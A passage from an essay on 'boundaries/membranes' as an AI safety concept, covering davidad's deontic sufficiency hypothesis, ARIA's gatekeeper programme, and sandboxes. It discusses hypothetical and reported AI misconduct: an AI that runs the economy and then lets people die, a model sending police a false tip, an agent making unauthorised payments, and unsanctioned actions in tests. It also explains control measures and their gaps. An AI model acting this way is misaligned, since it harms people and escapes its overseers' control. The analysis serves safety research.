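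An action can also appear to violate a causal boundary and still fall within the task. A court may order a bank to pay part of a firm's balance to someone the firm owes. The firm has given no instruction and objects to the payment, so the payment bypasses and overrides the firm's own decisions. That looks like a violation by Critch's definition, but making the payment is the whole task of the bank employee who carries out the order.

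### An AI that runs everything and then stops

The last case involves no intrusion. Roman Leventov, who has taken part in the alignment discussion of membranes, imagines an AI that automates the entire economy. It waits until people can no longer run their civilisation without it, then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, and they die. Leventov notes that this AI could be said to have respected everybody's boundaries. He expects that researchers can formalise boundaries and that different theories would usually put them in nearly the same place, but he objects that no simple rule of conduct follows from them.

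Critch's measures support his claim. Food enters a person through the mouth when that person decides to eat, so an empty shelf doesn't cross anyone's boundary. A cold house is less clear, because the body loses heat whatever the person decides, but the example needs only the lack of food. Nothing crossed a boundary in the years before the collapse either. People handed over each job because the AI did it better, and they lost the skill through ordinary forgetting.

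A baker who retires also stops supplying food, but we would not usually blame her. Her customers can go to another shop, and nobody had relied on her to stay open forever. The two cases differ in what people can do instead and what they had reason to expect.

An intervention can reveal the first of these. Suppose that switching the AI off in its first year would reduce a person's chance of surviving the next twelve months from 99% to 98%, and that switching it off after fifty years would reduce that chance from 99% to 10%. An observer who tracked the chance of survival without the AI would see the danger growing long before anything went wrong. This causal quantity may be very useful, but it measures dependence. We can use a boundary to check whether influence arrives by an improper route, but here people were harmed because something stopped arriving by the proper route. Dependence isn't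 always bad, either. A patient depends on a ventilator, and most city dwellers depend on farms.

Critch's framework can describe this kind of harm. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a living system lasts only if its environment stays hospitable enough, and the AI in Leventov's story had become a large part of that environment. But this condition does not make anyone responsible for keeping the environment hospitable, and a baker, a farmer and an AI may all be part of the same person's environment. davidad agrees that protecting boundaries would not cover everything that "safety" should include, and that people would probably have to specify some needs separately, such as clean air and water.

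One reply to Leventov is that the AI had in effect promised to support people, and that breaking the promise takes away something that was theirs. This gives the right verdict, but only by placing a promise inside a person's boundary. A promise has no membrane that an instrument could detect, and it binds people because of a practice of making and relying on promises. The reply also fails if the AI never promised anything. Judging the AI by its task doesn't require a promise to each person. If its job was to run the economy for the people who live in it, then it failed at that job by stopping without warning, much as a carer would by walking out without notice on someone who couldn't get out of bed.

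### Why a limit on leakage would not help

| Case | Causal verdict | Task verdict | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes a tumour | Crossing | Required | The patient agreed to it |
| An assistant turns a reader against the tram | No crossing | Outside, unless she asked for it | Her request sets the limit, and her eyes and ears carry both kinds of message |
| A model sends the police a false tip | No crossing | Outside | The form accepts any text, but people understand what it is for |
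| A bookkeeping agent pays a stranger £5,000 | No crossing | Outside | The bank checks the login and the owner cares about the purpose |
| An AI runs the economy, then stops | No crossing needed | Outside | The harm comes from withdrawing support |

Of these examples, only the surgeon crosses a boundary with permission, but such cases are common. Dentists and tattooists do it every day, and so do firefighters who break down a door and bank staff who carry out a court order. A rule against crossings is thus too strict for some jobs and too lax for others, and adjusting its strictness can't correct both errors. Suppose an AI may do anything whose infiltration stays below some limit. Real surgeons are never perfectly predictable, so the limit has to be above zero to permit surgery. Any such limit also permits every act with zero infiltration, including the slanted summary, the false tip and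 the payment to a stranger.

Bits are also a poor guide among acts that do cross a boundary. A bank could have either of two faults. With the first, a rounding error adds a penny to an account or removes one each day, with equal probability. With the second, there is one chance in a thousand each day that a thief gets past the bank's checks and empties the account. The example assumes that in both cases the cause lies in the environment and nothing else predicts the outcome.

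| Fault | Infiltration, bits per day | Average loss per day, if the account holds £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A penny more or less at random | 1 | £0 |
| One chance in 1,000 of losing everything | 0.011 | £10,000 |

The rounding error leaks about 88 times as much information as the theft. The figure for the theft would be the same if the account held £50, because conditional mutual information depends on how probable the outcomes are, not on what they are. This suits a measure of communication, since the number of bits needed to send a message doesn't depend on how serious its content is.

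Surgery shows the same thing in a more worrying form. Suppose a tumour is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and everyone knows when the surgeon will cut. A perfect surgeon always removes the tumour. Anybody who knows where it is, which is a fact about the patient's interior, can predict exactly what the interior will look like afterwards. The position of the blade adds nothing, so infiltration is zero, even though the blade has gone right through the skin and moving it would change everything. If instead the surgeon cuts one of the other seven places at random one time in ten, infiltration rises to

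0.469 + 0.1 × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.75 bits

The first term is the uncertainty about whether she misses, and the second is the uncertainty about where the blade goes if she does. In this example, more bits mean more harm only because harm and unpredictability happen to occur together. A poisoner who gave everyone the same fatal dose at a known time would score zero, like the perfect surgeon.

Testing by intervention would at least detect the perfect surgeon and the poisoner, since changing what either of them does changes what happens inside the body. It would not tell them apart, which requires weighing the changes by how much they matter, as the last column of the table does in pounds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure weighs changes by their effect on a system's survival, which does not depend on anybody's wishes. It would separate the surgeon from the poisoner, and it would rank the theft above the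 rounding error if losing £10 million would ruin the firm. If the firm could survive the loss, the theft and the penny would score as equally unimportant, even though the owner would consider the theft more important.

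## Causal boundaries as fixed limits on every task

Some alignment researchers would like causal boundaries to limit AI as a speed limit does driving, applying on every journey but leaving the driver to choose the destination. People would still set tasks by agreement, and an AI would reject any plan that broke through somebody's boundary, whatever the task. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes one such proposal, which davidad made in August 2023. Under this proposal, people would keep a superintelligent AI in a box and take out only plans that solve a limited task within a limited time. They would also verify that each plan meets safety criteria, which include leaving people's natural boundaries intact. In the shared flat, the flatmates would still decide what tidying the kitchen involves, and the boundaries would rule out some ways of doing it.

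### Safety before full alignment

Besides rules against harming people and overriding their autonomy, davidad wants a more ambitious rule against excluding them from cooperation, which he describes in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. An AI might predict people so well that it treated them like computer-controlled characters in a video game. If it first had to identify people by their boundaries, its designers could require it to treat them as players who make their own choices. In the same exchange, Chris Lakin replied that the boundary might dissolve in this case, because nothing inside somebody's brain would be hidden from an observer who could scan and simulate it.

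The proposal depends on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. (A deontic rule requires or forbids something.) *Safety First* (2024) quotes his statement of it. He supposes that there are some features of how the world develops over a finite period that people can understand. Each feature has a value of zero or less, and together they meet two conditions:

- if all the features stay near zero, humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe;
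- technology within the reach of science can very probably hold them at zero.

His analogy is hearing. Nobody has to understand music to protect an audience's ears, because it is enough to keep the sound below 80 decibels. If L is the loudness in decibels, the matching feature could be

f = min(0, 80 − L)

which is 0 at 70 decibels and −20 at 100. It is also 0 in an empty hall. The feature can therefore limit a concert, but it gives nobody a reason to hold one.

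For human survival, davidad hopes to find a property that follows from everything people would endorse after full reflection and that guarantees nobody kills everyone. He thinks boundaries may provide one. The guarantee matters more for safety than the link to what people would endorse, but it has much less support than the rule for ears, since nobody has shown that intact boundaries would keep a civilisation alive. The hypothesis may also hold only for a short time. According to a summary that *Safety First* quotes, davidad is optimistic about keeping people safe for a few weeks until someone finds a better solution, but relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

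In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin calls the boundary a "membrane". He suggests that keeping an agent safe may mostly mean preserving its membrane, whether the agent is a bacterium, a person or a nation. People whose membranes were preserved would stay alive and keep control of what was inside, but their lives might not go well, so Lakin offers the idea as an account of safety and not of full alignment.

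### What counts as piercing a membrane

In a reply to Lakin's post, davidad defined piercing by its effect on predictions. The definition compares two models of a person. In the first, outside influences reach the interior only through the senses. The second is the best model that has the same variables but also lets influences bypass the boundary. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the first model predict worse, relative to the second, than it would have without the act.

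Suppose the first model gives a flatmate who decides to go out a 90% chance of being in the street ten minutes later. Somebody then encloses the house in concrete, so she is still inside when the ten minutes are up. The model gave that outcome a probability of 10%, so the surprise is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Under a model that takes the concrete into account, the outcome is certain and the surprise is zero, so the gap between the two models is about 3.3 bits. Without the concrete, there would be no gap.

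Unlike infiltration, this definition should detect even the perfectly predictable surgeon, because it compares the world with and without the act. But if the flatmate was already locked in, the gap was 3.3 bits before anybody poured the concrete, so the concrete doesn't count as piercing, as davidad himself concludes. This seems a bad result, since the concrete would also keep out anyone who came to free her.

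A commenter had asked about a series of awkward cases, and davidad gave a verdict on each:

| Act | Does it pierce the membrane? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food | Almost surely not | Food needs a separate rule |
| Keeping back a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not | Leaving out a helpful act has no counterfactual impact |
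| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | It removes a normal ability to move around |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who will accept it because of an advert | Definitely not | It uses a tendency that the offer did not corrupt |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on how far the effect departs from normal human influence |

### What an intact membrane leaves out

Destroying someone's food doesn't pierce their boundary, so davidad adds food to the needs that people would have to specify separately, such as clean air and water. An AI can satisfy a prohibition on piercing by doing nothing, but it has to act to supply water, and somebody has to decide how much it should supply and to whom. Meeting each of these needs is therefore a task with its own task domain.

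Cancer is another accepted gap. It develops inside the Markov blanket, so an AI that only guarded the blanket would not cure it, and the summary in *Safety First* suggests that curing it would even conflict with preserving the boundary. The summary also says the approach should work against violence and pandemics, which come from outside. But pandemics may be harder. One commenter on Lakin's post pointed out that cells generally let viruses in, much as they let in nutrients, so the virus doesn't have to break through the membrane. The commenter could not distinguish viruses from nutrients without mentioning what the cell would prefer. Critch's paramecia example doesn't resolve this, because a cell that admits a virus may be following its own decision rule.

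davidad calls advertising a weak point of the whole concept. One remedy he suggests is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Less capable AIs in a sandbox would check each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would stop an assistant from turning a voter against the tram, but it would also stop the assistant from summarising the arguments. It could suit a machine that designs bridges, but not most of the jobs that people now give to AI.

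Other objections concern harm that never reaches the victim. In one commenter's example, Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer. He doesn't tell Steve, so nothing inside Steve changes. The commenter doubts that patching the definition would help against a clever AI trying to hurt Steve, because the AI could find gaps no human had thought of.

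Another commenter argues that every definition of the membrane faces a dilemma. If the membrane is narrow, a person can easily be destroyed without piercing it. If it is wide, everybody's membranes overlap, and people have to pierce them all day and rely on implied consent. Somebody fairly objected that the commenter asserted this about all possible definitions without proving it. The problem with narrow membranes does apply to davidad's definition, though, since burning a person's food is an easy way to kill them.

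It is also unclear whether the limit is absolute. Leventov argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical even though it violated his boundaries. Lakin replied that the theory might need to minimise the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Under an absolute limit, a robot could not tackle a gunman in the hall. A robot that minimised violations could tackle him, but it might also lock up one innocent person to prevent two assaults. Only the absolute version sets a fixed limit on every task, yet davidad had described his favourite goal for AI as *defending* the boundaries of sentient beings, which may require force.

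### Choosing which boundaries to protect

An AI that gave every causal boundary the same protection could hardly act. A robot that wipes the kitchen counter, for example, destroys many bacteria, each with its own membrane. Firms have boundaries too, and one commenter on Lakin's post argued that friendships do, because what two friends do together carries information about both of them.

The commenter proposed using a theory of information to weight the boundaries. The theory should give most of the weight to individual people without anybody writing that into it. This would be hard to achieve. If a sponge holds a billion bacteria, and each counts for a billionth of a person, then cleaning the sponge is as bad as killing somebody. A bacterium's weight has to be far smaller, but how much smaller can't be worked out from how well its membrane screens off its interior. Lakin asked why designers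 shouldn't simply write people into the rule. The commenter answered that such a rule might leave out dogs, or people outside a protected group, such as those who live in another state.

Both davidad and Lakin let people choose which boundaries to protect. Lakin wants a minimal membrane for each agent that humanity values. davidad has in mind mainly the boundaries of human beings, to some degree those of animals and plants, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. He also expects people to help decide which objects the AI's model of the world contains. This choice of boundaries is a moral judgement. It is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because people would not be equally happy with a rule that protected bacteria and ignored human beings. People can also dispute it. For example, a commenter on davidad's exchange asked when a foetus or a baby gets a boundary of its own.

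Property and municipal borders depend much more on convention, so somebody has to choose among several possible ones. The same commenter saw this as an advantage, because developers could build systems to match boundaries the law already protects. Such a limit would be easier to adopt, but it would no longer be fixed. The robot would need different rules on each side of a city border, and new rules whenever the city moved the border.

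Leaving property out is difficult because the narrow membrane doesn't protect anyone's food. Lakin suggested that a membrane wide enough to include property rights could solve this, but someone replied that the food they relied on belonged to a farmer. A wide membrane would therefore bring in the conventions of ownership and still leave out most people's food supply.

In the same discussion, Lakin said that he no longer wanted to treat piercing as necessarily objective. He thinks people should usually learn to ignore a distraction instead of blaming whoever caused it, partly because people who can declare their own boundaries can use them to make unfair demands. But he accepts that society blames a person who blows an airhorn in somebody's ear. The physics of sound doesn't determine when blame shifts from the listener to the person making the noise, although the damage an airhorn does to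 an ear is a good reason to blame the person who blows it.

### Why a causal fact should hold anyone back

The fact that a layer screens off an inside from an outside is not a reason to leave the layer alone. Critch and davidad provide a reason in different ways.

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes passages in which Critch aims for a good working relationship between humanity and AI. He believes that some principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to apply across species and scales. He also suspects that respect for boundaries is common among civilisations that can never meet but can reason about what the others would do. If so, an AI might have reasons for restraint that don't depend on human opinion.

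The weakness of this answer is that coordination can benefit only one side. Suppose each party loses 2 points by holding back and gains 5 by being left alone. If each holds back only because the other does, each has a net gain of 3. But a system too strong for anyone to intrude on gets the 5 points whatever it does, so it would only lose 2 by holding back. Critch's distant civilisations might give such a system a reason to hold back, if it thought that some of them were stronger than itself and cared how it behaved, but that is a speculative basis for people's safety.

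davidad's answer is moral, and it doesn't depend on how strong anyone is. People should not harm others or override their autonomy, and a boundary helps to identify who the others are and where they begin. A patient in a coma has nothing to offer in a bargain but has a full claim to protection on this account. A firewall between two companies is a better fit for Critch's account, since both companies gain from a rule against breaking in, even if a particular break-in would hurt nobody. The moral answer seems the stronger basis for a limit on every task. However, all its force comes from the claim about harm and autonomy, and none from the screening off.

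In davidad's arrangement, the AI doesn't need to accept either reason. He writes that it could work even if AI systems never valued human beings as ends in themselves, because people would discard any plan that failed the check. The designers have the reason for restraint and use the box and the check to enforce it, which in Bostrom's terms is capability control.

### From workshops to firewalls

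Work on boundaries peaked in early 2024. Lakin reports that 13 people, including davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Beck, met for a workshop on the concepts from 10 to 12 February. The writer Scott Alexander granted $40,000 for further projects and workshops. In April, many specialists in category theory attended a five-day workshop on the mathematics.

*Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (Topos Institute, 2024), a participant's account of the April workshop, describes what slowed it down. When a small group listed the key words and symbols from a talk on control theory, they found that each of them had been translating the talk into a different kind of mathematics. The participant had wanted to debate the meaning of "boundary" and "boundary violation", but the group was still negotiating over "system" and "dynamics". They drafted shared definitions of a system, an interface and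 an interaction, but had not yet defined time, the space of possible states or what it means to be part of a system, all of which Critch's definition of infiltration uses. Lakin distributed about $10,000 of leftover money in three small grants between June and September 2024, one of them for work on defining autonomy and boundaries.

Meanwhile, davidad was directing Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check whether another AI's actions stayed within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would need a mathematical model of the surroundings and a specification of what must not happen. The plan's example specification caps the probability that the AI being checked injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

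This measure counts each person a system harms, even if the system reduces injuries overall. Suppose a scheduling system serves 1,000 hospital patients. Without it, 30 of them would come to harm. With it, 20 do, but 15 of those would have been fine if the system had done nothing. The number of injuries falls by ten, yet the probability of harm by this measure is 1.5%, so the system would violate a 1% limit.

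The measure also depends on when the comparison starts, which somebody has to choose, just as somebody has to choose the probability limit. Leventov's AI runs the economy for decades and then stops. If "doing nothing" starts from the day it stops, stopping is the same as doing nothing and injures nobody. If it means never having run the economy, people would have kept their skills, and the AI is responsible for the deaths.

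The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that AI had improved faster than he expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay for specialised machine learning. It moved that money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations now focus on cybersecurity, Nora Ammann has become director, and davidad is a technical advisor. Presenting the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

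Ammann's plan does not mention Markov blankets or membranes around people. It keeps the comparison with doing nothing, and it treats acceptable risk as a choice that the people affected should deliberate over. One part of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis has survived. In a note to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Ammann explained that the programme might specify only which states of the world are unsafe, without attempting full alignment with what people intend. The programme has continued without the mathematics of boundaries, but the published reasons for the change concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so they are not evidence that the mathematics failed.

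Causal boundaries have returned in another form. In 2025, davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. It would protect connections that used to run on dedicated wires and now run over the internet, such as those between parts of a power grid or an air traffic control system. Engineers decide where this kind of boundary goes and which channels cross it, so nobody has to discover it in data.

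### Sandboxes and written scope

A sandbox is a closed environment for running a program, with a known set of channels to the outside. Hardware can help enforce its boundaries. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes a processor design that replaces ordinary memory addresses with "capabilities". An ordinary address is a 64-bit number, and a faulty or hostile program can often change it to reach memory it shouldn't. A capability also contains the limits of the memory it gives access to, and software can't forge one. Engineers can therefore divide a program into compartments and limit the damage when one fails. The researchers produced machine-checked proofs of key security properties before the design went into wide use, because any flaw in the design would be present in every chip based on it.

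Built boundaries have also held up under attack. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attempts to break them on a helicopter and other real systems.

A sandbox can block actions that nobody thought of in advance. If an agent's only output is 20 yes-or-no answers, it can send out at most 20 bits, whatever its abilities or goals. This limit is a channel capacity, so unlike infiltration it doesn't depend on which events usually happen. Twenty bits are still enough to single out one item among about a million, so even a narrow channel can carry a password. The guarantee also covers only the channels that the designers know about. In the incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the designers didn't know that the test environment was connected to the internet.

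A written scope can set limits that a sandbox can't enforce. In the London trip example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, software could enforce the agreed budget with a payment card that declines anything over it, the deadline with a login that expires after a day, and the choice of travel account by blocking access to any other. These controls would work even if the assistant misread its instructions. But the card would also pay for a hotel 100 miles from the meeting. Only an agent that understands what the trip is for can avoid booking that hotel, or recognise that a cancelled flight is a reason to ask for more money.

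Instructions in words have the opposite weakness, because an agent has to interpret them and then act on them. Anthropic's instructions failed to prevent the false tip to the police. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, closing the network connection would have prevented the unsanctioned actions without the model having to understand anything. With the connection open, those actions were a breach only because they went against what the testers intended.

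A sandbox also goes around the agent, whereas davidad and Lakin wanted to guard the boundaries of everyone the agent might affect. A sandbox is much easier to check, because engineers can list the channels out of a program they have built, but nobody can list all the ways an agent could affect a person.
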